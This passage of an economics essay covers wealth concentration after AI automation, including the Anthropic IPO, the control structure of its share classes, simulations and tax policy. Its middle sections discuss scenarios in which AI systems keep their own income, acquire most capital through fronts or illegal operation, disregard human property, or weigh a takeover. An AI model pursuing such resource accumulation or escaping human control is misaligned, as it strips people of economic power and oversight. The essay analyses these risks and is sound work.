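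Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by the time of the essay. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Small investors can't easily judge what such assets are worth, and a company that published the details would help its competitors. Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue, though AI might reverse it by making these assets easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

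Two of the largest AI companies have since gone public. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, raised $75 billion in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed its listing to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026), and to the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

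The listings disprove the claim that ordinary savers cannot own the leading AI companies. Many savers already had a small indirect stake through Amazon and Google, which are publicly traded and each held over $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price. Anthropic could also join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares.

But most of the gains up to that point had gone to people who invested in Anthropic or worked there earlier. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought a stake for $500 million in 2022. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake for about $1.3 billion in 2024, but at the offer price it would have been worth roughly $37 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever*. That is 74 times the original investment. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, so the company would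 have to be worth over $80 trillion for a buyer at that price to do equally well.

Few ordinary investors could buy at the offer price anyway. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for them. Since it offered about 7% of its outstanding shares, this comes to at most 1.5% of the company. Others had to buy on the market, where the price opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17.

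Anthropic's listing counts against one part of the forecast. Trammell and Patel suggest that in an extremely unequal world, companies won't bother to go public because everyone outside a small elite will have too little to invest. But Anthropic found it worthwhile to seek money from the public after committing to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The forecast may still prove right for a much more unequal economy, but the enormous cost of AI currently pushes companies towards public markets.

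New fortunes make the present generation more unequal, but they also keep people who are already rich from getting all the new wealth. Anthropic's staff are an example. They held about 1.8 billion stock options at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. These were worth more than $270 billion at the close of the first day of trading, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The economics blog Noahpinion estimates, in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, that the founders and employees together have as much wealth as the poorest third of Americans. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover among the richest to end when AI systems do the work of founders and employees. Investors would then receive what now goes to talented newcomers.

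Public shareholders received a claim to future income but very little control. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

### Countries without a way to catch up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and methods raise output quickly. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to disappear once machines no longer need workers.

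Suppose two countries have the same technology, but one has ten times as much capital per person. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one and capital's share of income is a third, the richer country's income per person is only 2.2 times as high. Capital earns almost five times the return in the poorer country, so investors have a reason to move capital there. In a fully automated AK economy, where output is proportional to capital, the return is the same in both countries and the richer country's income per person is ten times as high. If both countries save the same fraction of income, that ratio never changes. In this example, automation widens the income gap and removes the higher return in the poorer country that would have helped to close it.

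Countries with the right natural resources could be an exception. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But resources earn only about 5% of world income, so they could not make up for a lack of capital. Foreigners also own many of them, including about half of those in South Africa.

### Inheritance without wages

Today, young people build wealth mainly by saving from their wages. Sachs and Kotlikoff's model showed what happens to later generations when those wages fall. Trammell and Patel conclude that after full automation, a child's eventual wealth will depend on how much the parents own per child and how much of it they pass on. They expect education, talent and upbringing to have much less effect than they do now.

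The timing of an inheritance would also matter. If wealth grows at 12% a year, a fortune is about 37 times as large after thirty years. Someone who inherits at 60 could be poor for most of their life and then extremely rich. Trammell and Patel think parents may respond by giving much earlier.

A family that spends its fortune could never earn it back through work. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich people to make more use of trusts that pay income to their descendants but don't let them spend the capital quickly. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation earning a 30% return could do so and still grow by 25%. In both cases, the founder's instructions would keep the beneficiaries from controlling the money, possibly for centuries.

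These predictions depend on courts enforcing such arrangements and on governments leaving them alone. Large families would also weaken the concentration. In the saving example, if the high saver's heirs doubled in number every 23 years while the other families stayed the same size, no single heir would pull ahead.

### A simulation with unequal returns

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) tests some of these mechanisms with 2,000 simulated households over 600 periods, while machines' share of tasks rises from 50% to about 95%. Households spend 85% of their wages but only 35% of their capital income, and they earn different returns on their wealth. A household with high returns tends to lose half of its advantage in about eight periods. Returns don't depend on a household's wealth, so the simulation covers differences in luck or skill but not the special access of large investors.

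The main result is that inequality rises with the spread of returns but eventually settles, in an economy without taxes or government:

| Standard deviation of returns | Wealth Gini | Share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 12% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.63 | 24% |
| 7 percentage points | 0.75 | 39% |

Wossnig takes the middle row as the central case, based on Norwegian research on returns to wealth.

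The simulation assumes away most of what drives Trammell and Patel's forecast, so the two conflict less than they first appear to. In each period, 2% of households die and new ones with little wealth replace them, so large fortunes do not pass intact to heirs. The elasticity of substitution is 0.6, which keeps labour a bottleneck and limits output. Wage earners also keep buying shares. The results show that unequal returns don't lead to endless concentration of wealth while these forces remain, but the simulation doesn't test what would happen after full automation with secure inheritance.

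In Wossnig's tax simulations, a 2% wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income lowers it only to 0.58. He regards these effects as upper bounds, partly because the simulated government takes shares at book value without affecting their price. Under the wealth tax, the government ends up owning most of the capital. Households then own nearly equal amounts, but officials control most of the economy, which the household Gini coefficient doesn't measure.

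A second version adds AI owned by a foreign company. The company charges more than its service costs to provide, and the profit is about 13% of the country's output each period. It uses this profit to buy domestic shares and eventually owns about 70% of the capital. A 10% levy on AI revenue reduces this share to about half. Inequality within the country is lower than when the AI owners live there (a Gini of 0.54 compared with 0.60), but only because the richest owner is not in the statistics. This supports Trammell and Patel's concern about differences between countries and shows how national figures could hide them.

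The buy-up depends on the assumed profit, however. In a version without it, foreigners start with 60% of the capital and hold less than 5% after about 170 periods, because domestic savers and the government buy them out. The buy-up also depends on the assumption that foreigners can use their income only to buy the country's assets. If they spent it on the country's exports, money would still leave the country, but foreigners would not necessarily end up owning more of its capital.

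### Whose property, and under whose control

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks they leave the most doubtful premises unstated. These are that people will survive and remain the main owners of capital, and that they will be able to make sensible decisions among AI systems far more capable than they are. Another is that governments or courts will keep enforcing property claims of any size, even claims to the whole galaxies Patel mentions when he describes the essay's thesis.

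Trammell and Patel acknowledge that wars and policy could interrupt the process, and their forecast is explicitly about a world that AI has made more stable. But their conclusion that wealth will concentrate among some people assumes that people own the wealth. The arithmetic of saving applies equally to any owner, so it gives no reason to expect the richest owners to be human. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems could own property, they would earn the highest returns, and the compounding that favours patient families would favour AI systems over all families.

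Mowshowitz also disagrees that extreme inequality would be bad in itself. He would not mind other people owning galaxies if he and his family had a thousand times their present wealth and no longer aged. Patel would mind, even if everyone had an income of millions. But Mowshowitz does worry that great wealth brings political power, which is why Trammell and Patel want capital itself to be spread widely.

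The forecast also depends on control over investment. Trammell and Patel assume that AI advisers will eventually make all investment decisions, and that everyone with the same budget will get equally good advice. Differences in human skill would then stop mattering, so patience, risk-taking and initial wealth would determine who ends up richest. The argument requires the advisers to pursue their clients' interests for generations, even though the clients could no longer judge the advice themselves.

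## AI systems as owners and managers of capital

Growth models usually don't include AI systems as owners of capital, but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) does. Although the paper mainly compares ways of redistributing income, its framework also allows for income that no person receives.

### Software and hardware as separate factors

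In this framework, production takes physical capital K and cognitive work S. Physical capital includes buildings, robots and chips. Cognitive work comes from people, H, and from AI software:

Y = F(K, S)

S = G(H, AI)

Physical capital and cognitive work are gross complements, because every machine needs someone or something to operate it. Most growth models count an AI system and its chips together as capital. Here they are separate factors and can have different owners.

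The two can also earn very different incomes. Suppose an economy has one unit of physical capital and one unit of human work, and one unit of AI work can replace one unit of human work. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and cognitive work is 0.5, with equal weights, capital's share of income is S/(K + S), where K is physical capital and S is total cognitive work, human and AI.

| AI work | Output | Physical capital's share | Human work's share | AI software's share |
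|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 9 | 1.82 | 91% | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

AI software's share of income first rises and then falls. Firms can copy software onto every available chip, and after that chips and robots become the scarce inputs. Growiec and colleagues expect the same pattern, with physical capital eventually earning all income. This result requires cognitive work to grow faster than physical capital. If both grew at the same rate, as their paper elsewhere assumes for the long run, the shares would stay constant.

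An AI system that only sold its work would therefore end up with almost none of the economy's income. To keep a large share, it would have to acquire hardware.

### Five scenarios

| Scenario | Who does the cognitive work | Who receives the income in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | People, with AI's help | Workers and owners of physical capital |
| Partial automation | AI does some essential tasks, people do the rest | Workers and owners of physical capital |
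| Full automation under human owners | AI | Owners of physical capital |
| Dual human-AI economy | AI in one part of the economy, people in the other | Increasingly AI systems |
| AI disregards human property | AI | Whoever the AI systems choose |

In the first two scenarios, human work remains essential and eventually becomes the bottleneck. Because few people own AI software, inequality among people rises while the software earns a growing share of income, then falls back towards its earlier level as that share shrinks. Growiec and colleagues expect ownership of AI software to be more unequal than ownership of physical capital, and both to be more unequal than the distribution of skills, since everyone has exactly one brain. Under full automation, inequality depends only on who owns physical capital, much as in Trammell and Patel's forecast.

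The dual economy begins when AI systems start to keep the proceeds of their work. Companies might give them this authority under competitive pressure, or the systems might take it. Growiec and colleagues mention routes including legal personhood, a right to make agreements for a parent company, using people as fronts, and operating illegally. As long as AI systems respect human property, they and people accumulate capital side by side.

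In the last scenario, the AI systems stop respecting it, perhaps after a conflict over energy, land or minerals. People's incomes then depend on what the systems decide to give them, which could be nothing.

The paper gives no dates or probabilities for these outcomes. It does not specify people's preferences or the structure of markets, and it assumes that the distribution of each factor among people stays the same unless policy changes it. It can therefore show which way incomes would move, but not by how much.

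### Why AI owners resemble foreign owners

The framework has two ownership parameters. ζ_K is the fraction of physical capital that foreigners own, and ζ_AI is the fraction of AI software that they own. Before taxes and transfers, the people of a country receive

wages + (1 − ζ_K) × capital income + (1 − ζ_AI) × AI software income

Growiec and colleagues then use the same parameters for autonomous AI systems. They point out that income AI systems keep affects inequality within a country in the same way as income foreigners keep, because residents receive neither.

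For example, in the hundred-person economy with an elasticity of 2, output is 30.25, of which 2.75 is wages and 27.5 is capital income. Suppose one resident owns all the capital that doesn't belong to foreigners or AI systems.

| Fraction of capital that foreigners or AI systems own | Residents' total income | Richest resident's share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.25 | 91% |
| 50% | 16.5 | 84% |
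| 90% | 5.5 | 51% |
| 99% | 3.03 | 10% |

The other ninety-nine people earn 0.0275 each in every row. Inequality falls sharply, but only because the richest resident loses income. Falling inequality among people could therefore be a sign that AI systems are taking over the economy.

This effect depends on people receiving wages or transfers. If all their income came from capital, AI ownership would reduce everyone's income by the same percentage and leave inequality unchanged.

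The equivalence also holds only within one country. Income from machines owned by foreigners still goes to people somewhere, but the world's total human income falls when AI systems own machines everywhere. Within one country, the equations for the foreign AI company in Wossnig's simulation would therefore also describe a company owned by an autonomous AI system.

### How an AI-owned share could grow

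Growiec and colleagues expect the AI-owned share of capital to approach 100% in the dual economy, but they don't model how that share grows. As a simple example, suppose capital returns 30% a year in an AK economy without wages. People save 40% of their income, so their wealth grows by 12% a year. AI systems start with 1% of the capital and reinvest everything, so their holdings grow by 30% a year.

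With continuous compounding, the ratio of human to AI holdings shrinks at a rate of 18% a year. It starts at 99, so the two are equal after ln(99)/0.18, or about 25.5 years.

| Years | Human wealth, as a multiple of its starting level | AI-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6% |
| 20 | 11 | 27% |
| 25.5 | 21 | 50% |
| 40 | 122 | 93% |
| 50 | 403 | 99% |

(With yearly compounding, it takes about 31 years for the holdings to become equal, and human wealth grows 33-fold in that time.)

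In this example, people become far richer while their share of the economy falls almost to zero. This is relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of economic influence but remain well off. Absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs, doesn't happen here.

The whole economy's growth rises from about 12% a year to nearly 30%, but human wealth grows by 12% a year throughout. The acceleration comes entirely from capital that AI systems own, as Growiec and colleagues expect. The AI systems reinvest everything, so only people consume, yet human consumption falls from 59% of output to less than 1% after 50 years.

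These results come from the assumed ownership and saving rates, not from automation itself. If AI systems start with 0.1% of the capital instead of 1%, they take 38 years rather than 25.5 to own as much as people do. If they start with 1% but people save 80% of their income, it takes 77 years. If people reinvest all their income, as the AI systems do, the AI-owned share stays at 1%. If AI systems start with no capital and earn no income, their share stays at zero.

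People fare worse in the paper's dual economy than in this AK example. The human part of the dual economy relies on human work, perhaps with AI as a tool, and stagnates because more machines add little without more cognitive work to operate them. The AK example assumes that people can still hire AI systems to run their machines. Whether people's wealth keeps growing therefore depends on their access to AI services as well as their ownership of hardware.

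How well off people are also depends on what they want to buy. Suppose the price of land rises in step with total wealth. After 50 years, land would cost about 33,000 times as much as at the start, while people would be 403 times as rich, so their wealth would buy only about one eightieth as much land. Landowners would be protected as long as AI systems respected their property titles, but people who had to rent land could become poorer in absolute terms.

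### Managers, shareholders and residual control

In the paper, ζ_AI rises towards one when AI systems themselves administer the income from AI services. A company with human shareholders could still legally own that income. The parameter therefore combines the case where an AI system owns assets with the case where it controls assets that people own.

Human managers often control capital they do not own. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described large American companies whose shareholders were so numerous and scattered that managers ran the business with little interference.

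Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore later developed a theory of why it matters who has the final say. A contract can't cover every situation, so someone must have the right to decide in those it leaves open. Economists call this a residual control right. In their theory, owning an asset means having this right, so a shareholder who collects dividends but can't decide anything would not count as an owner.

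*Delegation Rights* (2026) explains that residual control affects how people bargain after making an investment, and therefore whether they invest at all. Suppose a café manager could increase profit by 50 by learning what local customers want, but would need at least 30 to make the effort worthwhile, and no contract can specify this effort in advance. A manager who owns the café keeps the 50 and makes the effort. If a chain owns the café, it needs the manager's knowledge and the manager needs the café, so they bargain over the 50 afterwards. An even split would give the manager only 25, so the manager doesn't make the effort and a net gain of 20 is lost. Efficiency is then a reason to leave control with the person who has the local knowledge.

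*Delegation Rights* considers AI agents that operate a person's account on an online platform. The person holds the account, but the platform may decide whether software can use it. A third party can therefore control how much an owner can delegate to an AI system.

### Where AI might move decisions

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is spread across the economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could weaken this argument in two ways. It can record knowledge that only people on the spot used to have, and it lets a central office process far more information. A café chain, for example, could use an AI system to learn local tastes from sales records. It would then have less reason to leave decisions to each café's manager, especially if data from one café improved decisions in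 the others.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

Goldfarb's published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI could also have the opposite effect. In many franchises, the hard-to-copy knowledge is headquarters' understanding of marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many local decisions. An AI system that could forecast demand and manage stock might let a restaurant owner do without the chain. Goldfarb also expects access to AI to spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI.

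Much therefore depends on whose knowledge AI copies and who can use the result. Goldfarb's argument concerns access to AI, and people can use AI without owning hardware. A restaurant owner could rent an AI system and make more decisions independently, while the rent went to a few owners of chips. AI could decentralise control and concentrate capital income at the same time.

Humans control both Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's headquarters and Goldfarb's restaurant, and Goldfarb explicitly assumes that AI remains under human control. But the argument about knowledge could extend to AI systems. If a chain's executives can't judge the advice of the system that runs its cafés, they can still overrule that advice but have no good basis for doing so.

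A 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gives a reason why an owner might earn more by not looking closely at what a manager does. As *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes the model, an agent has less reason to gather information if the principal has both the authority and the knowledge to intervene. The principal may do better by staying uninformed, because this makes a promise not to intervene believable.

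Applying the model to AI is speculative because it assumes an agent with its own interests that responds to incentives. An AI system that faithfully served its owner would gather the information without such incentives.

### Income and votes at Anthropic

The special shares that give Anthropic's co-founders and its trust control of the company carry no right to income at all, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company has five classes of common stock:

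| Class | Main holders | Claim to income | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company that the co-founders formed | None | 50.1% on general matters |
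| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The revised prospectus also lists about 1.7 billion ordinary (Class A) shares for the seven co-founders, including certain stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, these would be worth about $141 billion, roughly 13% of the company's value based on shares outstanding, or 9% of the fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion that The Tech Portal reports. The co-founders thus have a claim to about a tenth of the company's income and hold just over half of the general votes.

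The trust completely separates control from financial return. Its stock earns nothing, and Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, but they choose most of the directors. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

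It is less clear who would prevail in a dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards. If he is right, control would pass to the trust without changing who receives the profits.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has planned for when most of its co-founders have left. The founders' special stock would then disappear, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to replace the board quickly.

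OpenAI separates the right to profits from control of the company. When it completed its restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the business and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But the Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, so Microsoft's slightly larger stake gave it no power to appoint anyone to the board.

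People run all these bodies, but the same legal tools could give the final say to a trust or company whose human officers simply followed an AI system's advice. The shareholders' claims to income would not change.

### Can an AI system own property?

Current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own or transfer assets, according to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026). AI systems also can't make contracts in their own names. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) explains that a valid contract requires legal persons on both sides, so someone who uses an automatic online bidder makes an agreement with the company that provides it.

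Some recent laws cover digital assets, but they concern what people can own. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical things, and rights that a court can enforce, such as debts. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act, which became law in England and Wales in December 2025, confirms that something can be property even if it fits neither category. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats AI systems as valuable property of this general kind and proposes a registry to record who owns them. Every AI agent would then have an identifiable owner or controller responsible for it.

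Arguments for letting AI systems own property often start from corporations, which the law treats as persons although they are not human. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that similar status would let an AI system own assets, sign contracts and appear in court, but would also give it duties. Lawmakers could choose which rights to grant. For instance, they could let an AI system own a fixed sum but forbid it to invest the money, which would prevent the compounding in the AK example.

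Owning property might also make AI systems safer. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a 2025 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish to offer financial incentives to AI systems such as Claude. Such offers are credible only if developers can pay.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should have an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves) and the computing resources they need to exist. A superintelligent system whose existence was secure would have less reason to attempt a takeover, which would be risky and require a lot of resources.

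One objection is that such a system might accept these rights and attempt a takeover once it was stronger. *Against Coercion* replies that there would be many AI systems in different countries, each with secure rights to lose. If one tried to seize power, the others would join people in stopping it.

This assumes that the AI systems would gain more from protecting the legal order than from dividing human property among themselves. That could change as they grew richer. After 50 years in the AK example, people own only about 1% of the capital. AI systems would gain little by taking it, but people could also do little to defend it. The safety of their property would depend almost entirely on the AI systems' restraint towards people and one another.

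Another concern is that if an AI system owned itself, no human owner would be answerable for what it did. Legal personhood would partly solve this, because injured people could sue the system, but they could collect damages only if it had enough assets.

An AI owner may also be hard to identify. A corporation has a registered name and address, while one AI system can run on servers in several countries at once. If ten thousand copies were running, a court would have to decide whether they were one owner or ten thousand, and whether a copy with changed weights kept its claim to the property.

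An AI system could control assets even if the law denied it property rights. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* imagines a man who wants an AI companion to manage his intellectual property after his death, or to run a non-profit he founded. The paper suggests that, for now, the law may offer only a continuing contract and permission to spend limited sums. It warns that the line between managing someone else's property and owning property can quickly disappear in practice. If the system had wide discretion over investments and payments, and no heir or court could assess its choices, it would control the estate without legally owning it.

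## Taxation and political power when the state no longer depends on workers

When nearly all income is capital income, a 20% tax on it, divided equally among everyone, gives a person without capital 20% of the mean income. If the mean has grown twentyfold, that is four times the old mean. Full automation therefore doesn't have to make anyone poor if a government can collect such a tax and wants to pay out the proceeds.

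Governments now raise much of their revenue from workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on wages can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. American governments collect taxes worth about 25% of output. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages alone can't raise that much once the labour share falls below about 29%. At that threshold, the tax rate would have to be 87.5%.

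### What other taxes could raise

As long as people do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax at a constant rate, because it doesn't discourage saving. Suppose someone owns capital worth 100 that earns 30% a year, and the consumption tax is 25%. Spending everything now buys goods worth 80. Waiting a year turns the 100 into 130, which buys goods worth 104, so the reward for waiting is still 30%. A one-time 20% levy on the original capital would have the same effect, but a yearly 20% tax on capital income would reduce the reward to 24%.

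Governments rarely tax existing capital directly in this way, partly because owners would see it as expropriation and expect it to happen again. A consumption tax reaches the same wealth when its owners spend it. In the simplest model without labour, a very high consumption tax could make everyone's consumption almost equal without slowing growth. Korinek and Lockwood expect evasion, administrative costs and untaxed production at home to keep the rate much lower, so they would add a tax on capital income as a second-best measure.

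People also can't share out more consumption than the economy produces. If owners reinvest 90% of their income, consumption is 10% of output, and a tax that doubles every price leaves everyone else half of that consumption, or 5% of output. This limit would tighten over time if capital ended up with the people who save most, as Trammell and Patel predict.

A tax on land and natural resources avoids both problems, since it doesn't reduce the amount of land and owners can't move land abroad. But Trammell and Patel point out that the tax can't raise more than these resources earn, which is now about 5% of income. If the tax exceeded the rent, nobody would want to own the land. They conclude that it can't stop inequality from growing. It could still support people, because if mean income grew twentyfold, 5% of it would equal today's mean income.

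The table assumes that a small group owns all the capital, that mean income has grown twentyfold, and that owners don't change how much they save.

| Tax | What a person without capital could consume, as a share of mean income | As a multiple of the old mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of capital income | 20% | 4 |
| Consumption tax of 100%, when owners spend 80% of their income | 40% | 8 |
| Consumption tax of 100%, when owners spend 10% of their income | 5% | 1 |
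| All income from natural resources | 5% | 1 |
| All income from AI software, when hardware is the bottleneck | 1% | 0.2 |

The last row uses the earlier example in which AI software's share of income falls to 1% because chips and robots are scarce. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process, to become ineffective in the long run. Korinek and Lockwood favour token taxes more, but they mean a tax on what consumers buy, which is a form of consumption tax.

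Governments could also tax economic rents, meaning returns above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might earn large rents, and taxing them wouldn't discourage investment. But rents are hard to tell apart from a reward for risk. An investor who backed ten AI companies and lost money on nine would have needed a very high return on the tenth.

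### Capital flight and lower saving

Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, though they accept that it slows growth more than a consumption tax does. A flat consumption tax redistributes income but lets ownership become just as concentrated, which they want to prevent for political reasons. They would also tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to spend, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving.

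The owners may respond to a higher tax by investing elsewhere. They can leave their existing machines in place and build the next ones in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the returns. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment into the other. At a return of 5%, the second country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. At 30%, this takes about a year and a half.

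Under full automation, investors also no longer need to go where the skilled workers are, so they could build robot factories in almost any country, in international waters or in space. Trammell and Patel therefore consider an international agreement essential, but they expect it to be harder to enforce than it would be today. The United States was able to pressure Switzerland into giving up banking secrecy because Switzerland's economy is small. When growth depends on capital, a country that attracts enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

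Albrecht objects that an agreement would stop capital from moving but wouldn't make anyone save. If savers require a certain return after tax, they fund fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall.

In the CES example with an elasticity of 2, his figures for depreciation and saving mean that a machine costing 1 has to earn 0.33 a year, of which 0.30 covers depreciation and 0.03 goes to the saver. If every country taxes earnings after depreciation at 20%, the machine has to earn 0.3375, and the number of machines per worker falls from 9.8 to 8.2. The wage drops by 0.067 while the tax raises 0.061 per worker, so workers end up slightly worse off even if they receive all the revenue.

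This result depends on capital having reached a level at which savers stop adding to it. But in the same example, with 7% depreciation, a machine always earns at least 18% after depreciation, and savers need only 3%, so they have a reason to keep building under any tax below about 83%. As capital accumulates, wages become a negligible part of income, and workers have little pay to lose and a great deal of tax revenue to gain. Albrecht's argument is mainly about the decades before wages become negligible, and it is strong for that period.

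Redistributing output slows growth in a fully automated economy. In the AK economy that grows by 15% a year, suppose the government takes 20% of output and gives it to people who spend all of it, while owners save the same fraction of what remains. Growth falls to 11%, and mean income takes 29 years to rise twentyfold instead of 21. That is a substantial delay, but without the transfers a person who owns no capital would receive nothing.

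### A basic income or a share of the capital

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum without conditions. Universal basic capital gives everyone a claim to part of the capital and the income it earns. The two can give people the same income. If the government taxed away all capital income and distributed it equally, everyone would receive as much as under equal ownership, even though a few people still held all the shares.

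Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, partly because its payments rise automatically with the economy. A basic income has to be raised repeatedly, and the people who pay for it have a reason to lobby for smaller increases. The researchers add that recipients shouldn't be able to sell their holdings, because otherwise some would soon own far more than others.

Whether the public's share automatically keeps up with growth depends on how the scheme works. If the public holds a fifth of the shares in every company and companies grow by reinvesting profits, the public keeps its fifth. But suppose a public fund starts with a fifth of all capital, and all capital earns 30% a year. If the fund pays out all its returns while private owners reinvest half of theirs, it will hold only about 6% of the capital after ten years. To keep up, the fund must reinvest or receive new shares. One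 proposal that Growiec and colleagues cite would require large firms to transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund. It could base each firm's contribution on domestic sales, so that firms would not avoid contributing by moving abroad.

Korinek and Lockwood value public ownership as insurance, because nobody knows how transformative AI will be. A public fund that buys shares in advance earns little if progress stalls and a lot if machines replace workers, which is also when the government's revenue from taxing wages collapses.

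Another proposal, by Larsen and colleagues, would cap the total production of robots and computing hardware and auction tradable permits to build them. Each person would receive an equal share of the revenue. According to Growiec and colleagues, this amounts to a capital tax that pays for a basic income, but companies would find it harder to avoid than an ordinary capital tax because they have to pay before they build. A small number of owners would still hold the hardware.

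Money may not replace everything that people lose with their jobs. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that a basic income would be enough. He would use some of the revenue to subsidise low-paid work that people find meaningful. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research in which Korinek and Megan Juelfs found that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits, such as social contact or political stability, that people overlook when they decide whether to work.

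### Taxing capital that AI systems own

A consumption tax would fail if AI systems owned most capital and used its output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which a single AI entity owns everything and people live on what the government takes from it. They compare taxing this entity to harvesting a growing tree, because a larger harvest now means less growth later.

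Under the simplest assumptions, the best yearly tax on capital and output together equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. If capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year after the AI entity's own spending, the tax takes 4.8, or 24% of the growth. If people more strongly prefer smooth consumption over time, the best tax rises to about 11%. Capital then grows by 7% a year, compared with 15% under the 4% tax. People receive more under the higher tax for about 14 years, and less after that.

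Weinzierl asks why AI systems outside human control would allow anyone to tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's model assumes that people still run the tax system after losing control of all the capital, without explaining how. They also offer a reading in which the owners are a few very rich people who already consume as much as they want, but a government would still need some power over those people to tax them.

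Weinzierl argues that governments tax capital, against the advice of much economic theory, because doing so leads the public to see the political and economic system as legitimate. Where humans own the capital, this gives rulers a reason to redistribute, but only as long as they need the public's support.

### Why workers have had political power

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why a rich elite would accept democracy. When the poor threaten a revolution, the elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor have little reason to believe the promise because the elite can break it once the unrest has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible by giving the poor lasting power over taxes.

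In the simplest version of their model, a revolution destroys part of the economy and the poor divide the rest. The poor gain if the elite's share of income exceeds the share of output destroyed. Suppose a revolution would destroy half of output. If the elite receives 40%, the poor have 60% before the revolution and would have 50% of the original output after it, so they don't revolt. If automation raises the elite's share to 99%, the poor have only 1%, and a revolution would increase their income fiftyfold.

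In this model, automation therefore gives the poor a stronger reason to revolt. It also gives the elite more to lose from democracy, and so a stronger reason to use force. The outcome then depends largely on whether the poor could win. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces that reliably followed orders would remove that risk.

Ben Garfinkel points out in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) that democracy has been rare for most of the history of states and spread widely only in the past two centuries, along with industrialisation. If it spread because industrial economies made ordinary people's work more valuable and repression more costly, automation could reverse the trend by undoing those conditions.

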